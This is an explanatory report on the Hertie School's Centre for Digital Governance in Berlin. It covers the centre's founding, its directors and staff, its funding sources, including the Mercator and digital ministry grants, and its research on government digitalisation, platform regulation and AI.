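# The Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance: founding, people, funding and research priorities

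## The opening of the centre and its place in the Hertie School

The Centre for Digital Governance is a research centre at the Hertie School, a private university of public policy in Berlin. It opened in September 2019 under Gerhard Hammerschmid, a professor of public management. Daniela Stockmann, a political scientist who studies social media in Europe and China, has been its director since 2023. Its researchers study governments' use of digital technology, the regulation of online platforms and the effects of artificial intelligence on society.

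"Digital governance" means the formal and informal decisions and power relations that shape how people use and control digital technology. Examples include a law on social media, a ministry's choice of software supplier, and a company's decision to change what appears first in its users' feeds. Most of the centre's work falls under two narrower terms, government digitalisation and platform governance. Government digitalisation is the use of digital technology in public administration and public services, such as an online passport application. Platform governance means the rules that states, companies and users set for social media and other online platforms.

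Two EU laws, both passed in 2022 after the centre opened, now largely determine how platforms are governed in Europe. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out the duties of online services towards their users. A platform that removes a post must give its reasons and offer a way to complain. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create, for example to elections or children, and give outside researchers access to data for studying those risks. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with market power. For example, it bars the largest platform companies from ranking their own products above those of competitors and requires the biggest messaging services to work with smaller ones that ask.

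### The school and its Centres of Competence

The Hertie Foundation founded the Hertie School in 2003 and remains its largest funder. The heirs of the department store owner Georg Karg set up the non-profit foundation in 1974. The school teaches in English and offers master's degrees in public policy, international affairs and data science, an executive master's for working professionals, and a doctoral programme. It is small, with 938 students and 36 faculty members in August 2025, according to *Hertie Highlights*, its annual report for 2024–25.

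The Hertie School has the state recognition that private universities in Germany need. The Berlin authorities also granted it the right to award doctorates in 2012, according to its *State recognition*. The school reported that the German Science and Humanities Council, an independent body that evaluates universities, has since recommended renewing that right and praised the school's research. This is one of the few outside judgements on record, but the praise is weak evidence about any single centre because the council assessed the school as a whole and its doctoral training in particular.

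The Hertie School calls its thematic research centres "Centres of Competence". Each one brings together professors, researchers and staff in one policy field and runs research projects and public events. The school began to build up these centres around 2018. In March 2017, its board had chosen Henrik Enderlein, a political economist on the faculty, to become president in September 2018. The Hertie School (2017) presented the choice as a sign that the Hertie Foundation would continue to support the school's expansion. Enderlein, who oversaw the new structure as president, was also the founding director of the Jacques Delors Centre, the Centre of Competence for European policy.

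By autumn 2019 the school planned to have five centres. The Jacques Delors Centre and the Centre for International Security were already operating, two more were about to open, and a Centre for Sustainability was still being planned. The school's stated reason for creating them was to research the key governance challenges of the coming decades, which is broad enough to justify almost any list of subjects. It probably also wanted to be more visible, since outsiders can easily overlook a faculty of three dozen people, and a named centre gives funders and ministries a clear point of contact.

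The Hertie School now counts six Centres of Competence because it includes the Data Science Lab, which dates from 2018. The school's April 2025 advertisement *President* lists five research centres "and the Data Science Lab".

### From the opening to the public launch

The school announced the centre on 3 September 2019, the day it opened the academic year. The press release, the Hertie School's *New professorships for former IfW president Dennis Snower and security policy expert* (2019), was mainly about new professors. Its one sentence on the centre said that Hammerschmid would direct research on the effects and potential of digitalisation "for governance and administration". That description is close to Hammerschmid's own field, the public sector, and does not mention platforms or artificial intelligence. The Centre for Fundamental Rights, under the law professor Başak Çalı, was to begin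 work in the same academic year.

Stockmann had been at the school since 2017. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist known for her work on the ethics of AI, joined early in 2020 as Professor of Ethics and Technology. This gave the centre, within months of opening, a senior professor for each of the subjects it still works on.

The centre launched publicly on 12 October 2020, more than a year after it was announced, at the European Commission's representation in Berlin. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president then in charge of digital policy, opened the event with a conversation on European digitalisation. A panel then discussed the planned DSA, two months before the Commission published its proposals for both the DSA and the DMA.

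The panel discussed whether technology companies or governments should monitor and control hate speech and misinformation online. Prabhat Agarwal, who worked on platform regulation at the Commission, argued that the act went beyond what should or should not be online and would also create procedures for making such decisions. Stockmann wanted regulators to address the causes of harmful content, and saw the platforms' advertising-based business model as a major one. The two positions are compatible but lead to different laws, because better procedures alone would leave the business model unchanged. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center compared Europe with the United States, which had been slow to respond to the harms but, Schaake thought, was catching up with European rules on data protection.

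Hammerschmid, the director, used the evening to explain the centre's purpose. The Hertie School quoted Hammerschmid as saying that digital transformation is "not about making everything digital but about having a positive impact ...". Hammerschmid also spoke of a European model that rests on large public sectors and on values such as transparency and the rule of law. The setting was fairly friendly to that message, since the Commission supplied the venue, the main guest and one of the three panellists, and no panellist represented a platform company.

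A second launch event, on 29 October, addressed the link between digitalisation and the EU's green transition, which Vestager had raised at the first.

Some accounts date the centre to 2019 and others to 2020 because of these two beginnings. The director and the research programme were in place from September 2019, and the launch events introduced the centre to the public in October 2020, when the school was still calling it new. The Hertie School (2023) gave the founding year as 2019 when it announced a change of director. It has been less consistent about the sister centre, the Centre for Fundamental Rights, which was due to start in the academic year 2019/20 but has 2020 as its founding year in the annual report for 2024–25. The school's press releases also differ on whether the school itself was founded in 2003 or 2004. The school's reports of the centre's opening and launch don't explain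 the thirteen months between them. The obvious guess is the pandemic, which shut down most public events in Berlin from March 2020.

### A part of the school

The centre seems to be legally part of the school rather than a separate entity. The legal entity is Hertie School gGmbH, a non-profit limited company entered in the trade register at the Charlottenburg local court, according to the legal notice on the school's website. GERiT's *Jacques Delors Centre*, a page in a directory of German research institutions, lists the Centre for Digital Governance among twenty units of the Hertie School, alongside the other centres, several research groups and a number of individual professorships.

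If so, it is fairly safe to infer that the people who work at the centre have their contracts with the company. The school's 2025 advertisement is consistent with this, as it gives a figure of 260 employees for the whole institution and no separate figure for the centres.

The school also appoints the director. When Stockmann succeeded Hammerschmid at the start of the academic year 2023/24, the president, Cornelia Woll, announced that the school was "proud to appoint her". It is unclear from the announcement whether the president alone, the leadership as a group or the Academic Senate, which represents the academic side, makes the decision. Public sources also do not establish how long a director's term lasts or how freely a director can spend the centre's money.

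The rules for the president are much clearer. A search committee proposes a candidate, the Academic Senate has to approve, and the Supervisory Board then appoints the president for four years. The Hertie Foundation has had a strong position in that last step. In 2021 Bernd Knobloch chaired the Supervisory Board and was also deputy chair of the foundation's board, according to the Hertie School's *Prof. Dr. Cornelia Woll to become the new President of the Hertie* (2021). The foundation, which is the centre's largest indirect backer, therefore has some influence, at two removes, over who runs the centre. No known case suggests that it has used that influence on the centre's research.

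The professors at the centre belong to the school's general faculty. The school describes some of its professors as "located at" the research centres, but their professorships are their primary posts. Hammerschmid stepped down as director in 2023 but remained Professor of Public and Financial Management and continued to work at the centre. Stockmann teaches both digital and other subjects in the school's degree programmes. In one course, The Rise of China, students work through ten questions about the country's politics, economy and place in the world.

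The school had 35 professors in September 2019, when it was opening two centres, and 36 faculty members in August 2025. These figures may not cover exactly the same posts, but they too suggest that the centres have mostly grouped a faculty of stable size, with project researchers around it, and have not added many new chairs.

### Digital research elsewhere in the school

The Hertie School's centres do not strictly divide its research, so much of its work on digital technology takes place outside the Centre for Digital Governance. The most closely related work is done at the Data Science Lab, whose members use large datasets and computational methods to study public policy. Simon Munzert, who joined the lab in 2019, and colleagues published *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2025. They showed more than 2,500 people in Germany and the United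 States fictional social media posts based on real cases of hate speech, and asked what should happen to the posts and the people who wrote them. The answers depended mainly on the type of message and its severity. Many participants supported deleting hateful posts, but few supported harsher penalties, such as the writer losing their job, even in extreme cases.

This research is about platform governance and bears directly on the DSA's rules about harmful content, which Stockmann and the other panellists had debated in 2020. A reader who looked only at the Centre for Digital Governance would miss it.

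The Centre for Fundamental Rights approaches the subject from a legal perspective. Its project Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum-Seekers and Refugees examines automated decision-making in asylum and migration procedures. Cathryn Costello, a professor of fundamental rights, leads it with partners at the European University Institute and the universities of Copenhagen, Oxford and Zagreb, and the Volkswagen Foundation granted it €1.5 million. According to the Hertie School, the project arose from a concern that automated systems can be faster and more consistent than officials but still reproduce or worsen the discrimination in earlier decisions. The researchers therefore want to find out what "fairness" in these procedures means to policymakers, the public and asylum seekers.

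Using software to process asylum claims is a form of government digitalisation, so this project could also have been based at the Centre for Digital Governance. The school divides its work by discipline and professor as much as by topic.

### Changes at the top, and a new building

The Hertie School had several changes of president in a short time after the centre opened. Enderlein, who was president at the opening, resigned on 1 March 2021 because of cancer and died that May. Mark Hallerberg, who had welcomed the guests at the 2020 launch as deputy president, became acting president. Woll, a political scientist from Sciences Po in Paris, took office on 15 March 2022, according to the Hertie School's *Promoting science, fostering diversity* (2022). The school had already said that the five Centres of Competence would remain its strategy under Woll and that she would add her own agenda.

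Woll's term ended on schedule on 14 March 2026, without a successor in place. The next day, the managing director, Axel Baisch, and the three deans, Hallerberg, Andrea Römmele and Thurid Hustedt, took over jointly. In the Hertie School's *Quartet at the top* (2026), they promised continuity until a new president was elected. A gap of some months was foreseeable, since the school had advertised the post a year earlier with a start in September 2026.

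The school has now elected as president Daniela Schwarzer, an expert on European affairs and former head of the German Council on Foreign Relations. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Daniela Schwarzer*, a speaker's biography for a French economics conference, describes the election as recent and dates her departure from the board of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, to June 2026. European Forum Alpbach's *Daniela Schwarzer*, from another conference that year, still lists her as "President elect". Her term was due to begin in September, so she has very probably taken office since.

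The school's move to a new building is less certain. The school has long planned to leave its rented premises on Friedrichstraße for the Robert Koch Forum, a listed building on nearby Dorotheenstraße. The city of Berlin has put more than €60 million into the renovation, and the school is to occupy 10,500 of the 12,500 square metres, according to the Hertie School's *About our new campus*. The neighbours may matter more to the Centre for Digital Governance than the space, because the school has announced that the other tenants are to include the Einstein Center Digital Future, a Berlin research centre for digitalisation.

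The Hertie School first aimed to move to the Robert Koch Forum in the summer of 2025. In its annual report for 2024–25, it wrote that staff were preparing to move "next year", meaning 2026, and it has since given 2026–27 as the date in a social media post. Eller + Eller's *Redevelopment of the Robert Koch Forum, Berlin* also describes the move as still to come. There is no confirmation that it has taken place.

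## Directors, professors, fellows and staff

Gerhard Hammerschmid was the first of the Centre for Digital Governance's two directors and ran it until Daniela Stockmann took over in 2023. The Hertie School calls him the centre's "founding director", although the school itself created the centre.

In February 2020 the Hertie School (2020) named five professors who taught and did research at the centre: Hammerschmid, Stockmann, Joanna Bryson, Luciana Cingolani and Thurid Hustedt. Hammerschmid, Cingolani and Hustedt all held posts in public administration or public management, so the early centre tended to focus on government digitalisation. None of the five held a professorship in law or economics, although platform regulation depends heavily on both. The centre had to get legal expertise from colleagues elsewhere in the school, such as those at the Centre for Fundamental Rights.

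### The first five professors

Hammerschmid's field is public and financial management, which deals with how public bodies organise their work, spend money and manage staff. This matters for digitalisation because new software often changes little in an office that keeps its old procedures. In May 2024 the Hertie School listed Hammerschmid's subjects as public management reform, government digitalisation, artificial intelligence in government, innovation and personnel management in the public sector, and organisation theory.

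Hustedt, Professor of Public Administration and Management, joined the school in 2018 after working at the Free University of Berlin and the University of Potsdam. Hustedt studies the relationship between politicians and officials, administrative reform, and the difficulty of getting public authorities to work together. This difficulty is a large part of government digitalisation in Germany, where the federal government, sixteen states and thousands of municipalities share responsibility for public services, and a single online form can require several of them to agree. Hustedt became a dean at the Hertie School in 2022, and at the time was also managing editor, with Sylvia Veit, of *der moderne staat*, a German journal on public administration.

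Cingolani, the third specialist in the field, was Assistant Professor of Public Administration and the only one of the five not yet a full professor.

Stockmann brought to the centre her research on platforms, which examines relations between governments, platform companies and citizens in China and Europe. The Chinese state controls its platforms far more tightly than any European government does, so the comparison makes it easier to see what is specific to the European approach. She has a doctorate from the University of Michigan and was an associate professor at Leiden University in the Netherlands before joining the Hertie School. Her book *Media Commercialization and Authoritarian Rule in China* (2013) won the 2015 Goldsmith Book Prize, awarded by a media research centre at Harvard. The prize is one of the few outside assessments of work by anyone at the centre, although the book predates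 the centre and covers a different subject.

She has also advised the Dutch foreign ministry and the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. According to *Danie Stockmann*, her speaker biography for re:publica, a 2025 Berlin conference on digital society, she has advised policymakers, including some in the United States, on Chinese foreign policy and European social media governance.

Bryson supplied the technical knowledge of artificial intelligence. She has degrees in psychology and AI, including a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. From 2002 to 2019 she worked in the computer science department at the University of Bath, where she founded the AI research group. She became interested in ethics as a doctoral student, when she noticed how much confusion humanlike machines caused, and this led to her first paper on AI ethics, "Just Another Artifact", in 1998. She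 later helped write the Principles of Robotics for the British research councils, which she describes as the world's first national-level AI ethics policy. She was also a member of Google's short-lived advisory council on AI, set up in 2019.

Bryson said in the school's announcement that she was moving from a computer science department to a school of public policy because questions of governance had become so central to the further development of AI that they needed "a comprehensive approach". She added that colleagues who studied policies and governments would help her test her theories, and that she would be better informed when recommending policy. From July 2020 to July 2023 she was one of Germany's nominees to the Global Partnership for AI, an international body in which governments and experts work together on AI policy.

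### Bryson as a "founding professor"

Some biographies, including the World Economic Forum's *Joanna Bryson*, call Bryson a founding professor of the centre. She probably wrote the Forum's biography herself, since it ends with a complaint that the Forum doesn't recognise digital governance as an area of interest.

The school, however, announced that Bryson would "continue to expand the newly established Centre for Digital Governance" with Hammerschmid and other colleagues. By then the centre had existed for about five months and had a director. Her own biographies from November 2019 to February 2020 give her new professorship and starting date but do not use the phrase "founding professor", so she seems to have adopted it later.

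The phrase is fair if it means that Bryson was one of the first professors, who were all in place before the public launch in October 2020. It applies equally to Stockmann, Hustedt and Cingolani. It would be misleading if it meant that Bryson helped set up the centre, because there is no public evidence that she took part in the decision to create it.

### The change of director in 2023

The school announced Stockmann's appointment on 31 August 2023. Cornelia Woll, then its president, thanked Hammerschmid for "building the success and visibility" of the centre. Woll also said that Hammerschmid's knowledge of public administration and skill in academic management had been crucial in attracting faculty, students, alumni and practitioners, and in helping to shape the debate on digital policy in Germany and the EU. One would expect an employer to praise an outgoing director this way, and the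 school offered no supporting figures or examples. The claim about the policy debate in particular would need outside evidence.

The announcement contains no reason for the timing of the change. Hammerschmid had served for four years, which is also the term of the school's president and of the deans it appointed in 2022, so an ordinary rotation is the most likely explanation.

Stockmann described her aims mostly in terms of the harm digital technology can do. She accepted that many aspects of it are good for democracy and public well-being, but listed growing concerns about destructive content, the manipulation of elections, monopoly power, limited access to data and the rapid progress of AI. She said researchers needed to examine current policies critically and work towards new solutions at a time when "challenges seem to outweigh opportunities". She planned to keep bringing academics together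 with regulators, policymakers and civil society groups. She wanted to build closer ties between the "digital natives" at the school, presumably its students and recent graduates, and people working in research and policy.

Hammerschmid's message at the 2020 launch had been more hopeful, emphasizing the good that digital transformation could do for society. Part of the difference comes from their fields. Scholars of public management mostly see governments as users of technology and ask how they can use it better, while Stockmann mostly studies governments as regulators of privately owned technology, and regulation starts from a problem. The timing probably matters too, since the DSA had become law in the meantime and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made AI a much more pressing political subject.

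As director, Stockmann has publicly argued for one of the changes on her list, greater access to social media data for researchers. At re:publica in 2025, she took part in a panel on why researchers need this access to protect democratic institutions. Such access would help her own research and that of most others who study platforms.

The handover changed the centre less than these differences suggest, because Hammerschmid stayed on its faculty and continued to lead large projects. One was the Initiative for an Effective State, a cross-party effort to reform German public administration under the patronage of President Steinmeier. The centre coordinated the initiative, with Hammerschmid as academic director. Two years after Stockmann took over, the Hertie School's *Hertie Highlights Annual Report 2024–2025* listed this project from her predecessor's field first among the centre's achievements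 for the year, ahead of two projects on platform regulation.

### The director and the professors in 2026

Stockmann very probably still directs the centre in December 2026. Her profile on the Hertie School's website, *Prof. Daniela Stockmann, PhD*, listed her as director in April 2026, and there is no known announcement of a successor. If she also serves four years, her term will run until the summer of 2027.

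Since February 2026, Hammerschmid and Hustedt have jointly led a three-year project at the centre on the digital culture of German public administration. It covers officials' digital skills and their willingness to change how they work. The Hertie School (2026) presented the project as a continuation of the Initiative for an Effective State.

Of the five, Hustedt has held the most senior positions at the school. The school appointed Hustedt Dean of Graduate Programmes in 2022 for a term due to end in 2026, and it is unclear whether it has extended that term. Hustedt also joined the school's four-person interim leadership in March 2026, probably for about half a year.

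The school's annual report for 2024–25, which includes faculty changes up to December 2025, still lists Bryson as Professor of Ethics and Technology.

Cingolani has left the faculty and is not among the professors in the same annual report. In April 2026 the Hertie School still listed Cingolani as a fellow of the Centre for Digital Governance for 2024 to 2026, so the fellowship has ended or is about to end.

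The centre does not seem to have replaced Cingolani with another professor. In May 2024 the school's faculty page listed Bryson, Hammerschmid, Hustedt and Stockmann as the centre's professors, and all four had been there in February 2020. The school had since hired other professors whose work touches on digital technology, such as Drew Dimmery, who became Professor of Data Science for the Common Good in January 2024, but it did not give them posts at the centre. With only four professors, one of them also a dean, the centre is vulnerable to any single departure, and if Bryson left it would lose its only senior specialist in AI.

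### Fellows, researchers and staff

The Hertie School gives the title "fellow" to people who have a lasting connection with it but generally do not hold one of its regular professorships. In April 2026 it listed 31 fellows. Many are former professors, such as Başak Çalı of the Centre for Fundamental Rights. Others have careers outside universities, including Armand Zorn, a member of the German parliament, and Kostas Bakoyannis, a former mayor of Athens. Cingolani is the only fellow listed with the Centre for Digital Governance, and the only one whose title has dates attached. The centre seems to use the fellowship to keep working with a former colleague.

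Postdoctoral researchers, who have a doctorate but not yet a permanent academic post, do much of the daily research at a centre like this one. Their posts tend to last only a few years because project grants often pay for them. Philipp Darius was one of the centre's postdoctoral researchers in January 2026, according to *Philipp Darius*, a profile by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body that studies threats to reliable information. Darius has a doctorate in political science from the Hertie School, with a dissertation on social media platforms and the risk that they increase political division. Darius now studies how political campaigns use data and communication technology, the role of AI in elections, and the regulation of technology under laws such as the DSA.

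Darius also works with organisations outside the university, including the German branch of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, and the media monitoring company Unicepta. This work includes teaching people to recognise disinformation and developing methods to track it, which fits the centre's stated aim of linking research with policy and civil society. Darius is also one of the centre's researchers who trained at the school.

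Doctoral researchers enrol in one of the doctoral programmes the school takes part in. The school had 74 doctoral researchers in August 2025, up from 67 a year earlier, and 56 of the 74 were in its own Doctoral Programme in Governance. It does not break these numbers down by centre, so it is hard to say how many work on digital governance.

The administrative staff appears to be small. Maïté Kersaint was centre manager in April 2026. Centre managers usually handle budgets, events and project administration. Stockmann shared a faculty assistant with Anke Hassel, a professor of public policy attached to the Jacques Delors Centre in 2024, so the school evidently assigns some support staff to professors rather than centres.

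### Visiting scholars

The centre also hosts visiting researchers from other institutions. Under terms the Hertie School had published by May 2024, a visit usually lasts three to six months between September and June, and the centre can renew it. Doctoral researchers, recent doctoral graduates and university teachers can apply. Staff of governments, international and humanitarian organisations and private research institutes can also apply if they have suitable professional experience.

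Visitors pursue their own research. The centre lists them on its website, gives them access to the school's library and offers them a desk if one is free. In return they have to attend the centre's events, contribute to its research and spend some time on joint work.

The centre pays visitors no stipend, so they need a salary, a scholarship or savings to cover several months in Berlin. This favours people with a secure post or a grant from home. The centre welcomes citizens of all countries and particularly encourages women and minorities to apply, but this is unlikely to do much for those who can't afford to come.

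Applicants write directly to the professor at the centre whose research is closest to their own. Senior researchers send only a CV and a letter explaining how their work fits the centre's. Doctoral researchers also send a research proposal or dissertation outline, their academic records and proof of enrolment. Applicants have only four professors to write to, so their chances probably depend a good deal on whether one of the four has the time and interest to host them.

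## How the centre is funded

The Centre for Digital Governance gets money from the Hertie School's general budget, which pays for professorships and the running of the school, and from third-party funding. Researchers win third-party funding from outside bodies such as foundations and public research funders. It pays for individual projects and usually ends after a fixed time.

No public source gives a budget for the centre, and its annual cost can't be worked out from what is published. The school's annual report for 2024–25 has one profit and loss statement for the whole institution and no figures for individual centres. The centre's web pages and its funders' announcements cover only individual projects, but they show who pays for much of the research.

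### The school's finances

The Hertie School reported an overall budget of €30.8 million for 2024–25. Its profit and loss statement lists €29.1 million in revenues and grants, of which the Hertie Foundation gave €11.035 million, or 38%. The four master's programmes earned about €7.5 million, presumably almost all from tuition fees. Other grant-giving bodies supplied €6.9 million, and most of the rest came from executive education.

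The school also reports a "self-financing ratio" of 64%. It does not define the term, but the figure fits the share of its budget that does not come from the Hertie Foundation. The term makes the school sound a little more self-sufficient than it is, since a good part of that 64% is grants from other organisations.

Third-party funding came to €6.5 million, about a fifth of the budget, up from €4.1 million in 2020/21 and €1.2 million in 2010/11. The school attributes the growth to its faculty's increasing success in winning third-party projects, though inflation must account for some of the recent rise.

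These school-wide totals are a poor guide to the Centre for Digital Governance's funding, because six centres and a number of professors outside them all bring in grants, and a single large grant can change the totals substantially. The Volkswagen Foundation's grant for the asylum project, for example, went to the Hertie School's Centre for Fundamental Rights.

The centre's share of the general budget is also hard to work out because its professors teach as well. Even the school's accountants would have to decide how much of Daniela Stockmann's salary to count as a cost of the centre. Donors pay for some of the school's professorships. The Wübben Stiftung Wissenschaft, a German science foundation, supports a new chair in international law, and a Swedish foundation supports one in military strategy. No known donor pays for any of the four professors at the Centre for Digital Governance, so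 the general budget very probably covers them. Their salaries are likely to be the centre's largest fixed cost, which would make the Hertie Foundation its most important funder even in years when it pays for none of the centre's projects.

### From a grant to jobs: the Mercator project

The centre's best-documented grant comes from Stiftung Mercator, a large private foundation in Essen. The foundation is paying €1.05 million over 36 months for the study of digital culture in German public administration that Gerhard Hammerschmid and Thurid Hustedt began in February 2026. That is €350,000 a year, or about 5% of the third-party funding the whole school received in 2024–25.

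The Hertie School (2026) dated its announcement of the grant 17 December 2026, but the year must be a mistake for 2025. In the announcement, the February 2026 start is still in the future, and the school was already advertising for a student assistant on the project on 30 December 2025 (Hertie School, *Student Research Assistant*, 2025).

Hammerschmid and Hustedt observe that Germany still lags far behind other advanced economies in digitalising its public sector, despite years of investment and reform programmes. They ask how far officials' digital skills and organisational culture explain this, how an administration can develop a "digital administrative culture", and whether anyone can measure one. Measurement may be the hardest part, because "culture" easily becomes a label for whatever money, law and software don't explain.

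The researchers plan to combine case studies, interviews and surveys. They will also run workshops and "learning journeys" for people in government, set up an advisory board, and create a platform to connect and support those trying to change German administration from within.

Most of a grant like this usually goes on salaries. The Hertie School's *Research Associates* advertised two half-time posts for research associates, each for three years and with the option of writing a doctorate. Besides collecting and analysing data, the associates organise events, write policy briefs and keep in touch with government officials, so they need good German. The pay is at grade E13 of the German states' public-sector scale, the usual grade for researchers with a master's degree.

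A third post, also for three years, is for a postdoctoral researcher who leads the team. The Hertie School's *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2026) appeared on 15 January, about two weeks before the earliest starting date. The duties include research for academic journals and liaising with the foundation and two planned advisory bodies. A full-time post at this grade costs an employer very roughly €85,000 a year. If the postdoctoral post is full-time, the three posts would take about half the grant, leaving the rest for student assistants, surveys, events and overheads.

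### The digital ministry and other funders

The largest known grant to the centre comes from the German government. In July 2026 the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation awarded about €3 million over three years for the project Plattform #Staatsmodernisierung ("platform for state modernisation"). According to the Hertie School (2026), the centre will lead research to support the government's administrative reforms and will independently evaluate how well they work. The centre expects to publish first findings within a year and a final report in the summer of 2029.

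Together, the ministry and Stiftung Mercator provide about €1.35 million a year, equal to a fifth of the school's third-party funding in 2024–25. This is the best available indication of the centre's size, although partner organisations may receive part of the ministry's money.

Both projects follow from the Initiative for an Effective State. The Hertie Foundation, the Fritz Thyssen Foundation, Stiftung Mercator and the ZEIT Stiftung Bucerius supported it with money and organisational help, according to Stiftung Mercator's *Initiative presents final report on state reform*. Hammerschmid and the journalist Martin Klingst ran its head office at the Hertie School, as Stiftung Mercator's *Launch of Initiative for an Effective State* had announced. There is no published figure for what the four foundations paid.

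The main known funder of the centre's work on platforms is the Knight Foundation, which is American and supports journalism and democracy. Since September 2023 it has funded Digital Governance for Democratic Renewal, a joint project of the centre and Columbia World Projects, a policy initiative of Columbia University. Neither partner has published the amount. A headline in Columbia World Projects' *2025-2026 CPE Faculty Grantees Named* places the Knight-funded research on platform regulation "at Columbia World Projects", so the grant may have gone to Columbia, and it is unclear how much has reached the centre.

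The European Union has paid for research on both subjects. Its Horizon 2020 programme funded TROPICO, a project on collaboration in public administration. Hammerschmid and colleagues, including two doctoral researchers, compared the digitalisation strategies of eight European countries in one TROPICO study, according to the Hertie School's *Is the digital transformation of the public sector governed by networks*.

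Stockmann's best-known grant was a European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grant, an EU award for early-career researchers, to study online political discussion in China. It totalled €1.5 million, shared with Leiden University, according to the Hertie School's *Authoritarianism 2.0*. The Hertie School's share was €534,765, according to CORDIS's *Authoritarianism2.0*, the EU's official record. Stockmann planned to hire a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral assistants and to carry out the first nationally representative survey of how people in China experience these discussions. She wanted to include people who only read them, since they outnumber those who post.

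Her team found that the design of a platform affected how people used it. The messaging service WeChat and the forum Baidu Tieba encouraged people to form opinions, while Weibo, which resembles Twitter, helped opinions spread between social groups.

Stockmann brought the grant with her from Leiden in March 2017 (Hertie School, 2017). It ended on 31 August 2019, according to GSI's *Authoritarianism2.0* (2014), a library record at a German research laboratory. The school announced the new centre three days later, so the grant is part of the background to the centre's research on platforms but was never part of its income.

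Stockmann is also one of two Hertie School researchers in the Berlin Centre for Consumer Policies, a network of Berlin institutions. The Leibniz Association, a German research organisation, renewed its grant to the network for four years at €283,300 a year, according to the Hertie School's *Berlin Centre for Consumer Policies (BCCP) awarded 1.1 million euro research grant*. At least seven institutions share that sum, so the Centre for Digital Governance can only have received a small part of it.

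### What project money does to the research

Project money has shifted the centre towards public administration. The two large grants of 2026, worth about €4 million together, pay for research in Hammerschmid and Hustedt's field, even though the director is a scholar of platforms. None of the known grants is mainly for research on artificial intelligence, the centre's third subject. Joanna Bryson can work on AI without a grant because she has a professorship, but she would need a grant to hire a team.

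Funders also have their own agendas. Stiftung Mercator runs a programme on cultural change in government and pays for other work in the same area. DigitalService (2025), the federal government's software unit, announced one such project, a two-year effort to collect officials' practical experience for policymakers. It is hard to tell, but Hammerschmid and Hustedt probably shaped their project to fit the programme and also found a foundation that already shared their interests, as most successful applicants do. Success also tends to bring more money for the same subject. The Initiative for an Effective State gave the centre a record in administrative reform, and two funders then paid it to continue.

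A professor can keep working on a subject after its grant ends. Stockmann published a journal article with Ting Luo on censored political discussion in 2025, six years after the ERC funding ended. Junior researchers don't have that security. The Mercator posts will end around the beginning of 2029 and the ministry's project that summer, so much of the centre's team on public administration could lose its funding within about half a year. The doctoral researchers are particularly short of time because a doctorate in Germany often takes longer than three years, and they also have events to organise.

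In October 2025 three foundations, including Stiftung Mercator, gave €4 million in institutional funding to the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), another Berlin centre for digital research (HIIG, 2025). An institute can use such money to keep experienced staff between projects or to start work on a subject that no funder has yet chosen. The Centre for Digital Governance has no known grant of this kind, although its professors' permanent posts serve part of the same purpose.

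### Funders' influence and disclosure

Stockmann has written about the risk that funders influence research. *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability* (Scott, Stockmann and colleagues, 2025) draws on five Knight Foundation-supported meetings of researchers, regulators and civil society groups. Participants feared that money from governments or platforms could compromise the people meant to hold them to account. The report recommends distributing money through independent bodies that use peer review and disclose conflicts of interest, and making grants longer and more flexible. Stockmann and her co-authors have an interest in these recommendations, since centres like theirs would benefit.

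The ministry's grant is a good test of these standards. Scott and colleagues wrote about research on social media, but their worry applies at least as strongly when a ministry pays researchers to evaluate its own reforms. The minister, Karsten Wildberger, welcomed the scrutiny and called the project "our scientific partner". A partner who helps carry out a reform may find it awkward to report that the reform has failed. The school's announcement contains nothing about peer review, how the ministry chose the centre, or who decides what the researchers may publish.

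Two of the ministry's state secretaries also had ties to the school in December 2025. Markus Richter sat on its Board of Trustees, and Luise Hölscher sat on a council that advises it on its curriculum. Neither body is known to have a say in the centre's research. A more serious difficulty is that the centre may judge reforms that its own people helped to propose. According to the school, the new government took up recommendations from the Initiative for an Effective State. Hammerschmid and Klingst, who ran the initiative's office, also accepted the ministry's award. There is no evidence that any of this has changed a finding, and the first results are not due until 2027.

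The Hertie Foundation has the most formal power of any funder. Three of the four people listed on the school's Supervisory Board in December 2025 held posts at the foundation. But its interests are broad, and it has less at stake in any particular finding than a ministry whose reforms are under review.

There is no public evidence that a technology company has funded the centre's work. The school itself has corporate partners, including the software company Adobe, the IT consultancy Sopra Steria and the consulting firms KPMG and McKinsey. Sopra Steria sells digital services to governments, so it would matter if it funded research on government digitalisation. But the school's list of partners covers scholarships, professorships and events as well as research, and does not link any company to a particular centre.

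The list is also only "a selection" and omits amounts, so it cannot rule out company money. Disclosure for individual projects varies. The school published the sums for the ministry's and Stiftung Mercator's grants, and credited the Knight Foundation in its annual report. But it names no funder on its web page for *Digital Governance for Democratic Renewal*, its joint project with Columbia. In the annual report, it names the non-profit ARTICLE 19 as a partner in the centre's project on enforcing the Digital Markets Act, but doesn't state who pays for the project. A full list of funders and amounts would easily settle whether the centre, which studies how to regulate technology companies, receives company money.

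## Research priorities and how they changed

In 2019 the Hertie School announced the Centre for Digital Governance as a place for research on digitalisation in governance and administration. *Meet the Centre for Digital Governance*, the school's undated invitation to students from Gerhard Hammerschmid's years as director, describes the research more fully. The centre's first subject was "digitalisation (and artificial intelligence) in government", with AI only in brackets and only as something governments use. The centre also studied what digital technology does in authoritarian states, how to regulate "platform economies", and "digital capacities", roughly the skills and systems an organisation needs to use technology well.

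The centre now has three research strands, which the Hertie School describes in its 2024–25 annual report as how civil servants and governments adapt to new technology; how to regulate companies that provide digital services, especially social media platforms; and how digitalisation affects society, with a focus on AI.

The main addition is the third of these, which made AI a separate subject. The short description no longer mentions authoritarian regimes, but Daniela Stockmann still researches China in the strand on platforms. "Digital capacities" has moved into the government strand, where, according to the Hertie School's *Digitalisation of government*, researchers ask how states can get better at delivering services, coordinating, regulating and analysing. "Platform economies" has become "platform governance and social media", which shifts the emphasis from markets to public debate.

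The centre's stated approach has hardly changed. The Hertie School's *Mission* and the old invitation both describe it as combining a public policy perspective, on regulation, ethics and relations between government and business, with a public management perspective on changing government. Its professors roughly fit the same division, with Stockmann and Joanna Bryson on the policy side and Hammerschmid and Thurid Hustedt on the management side.

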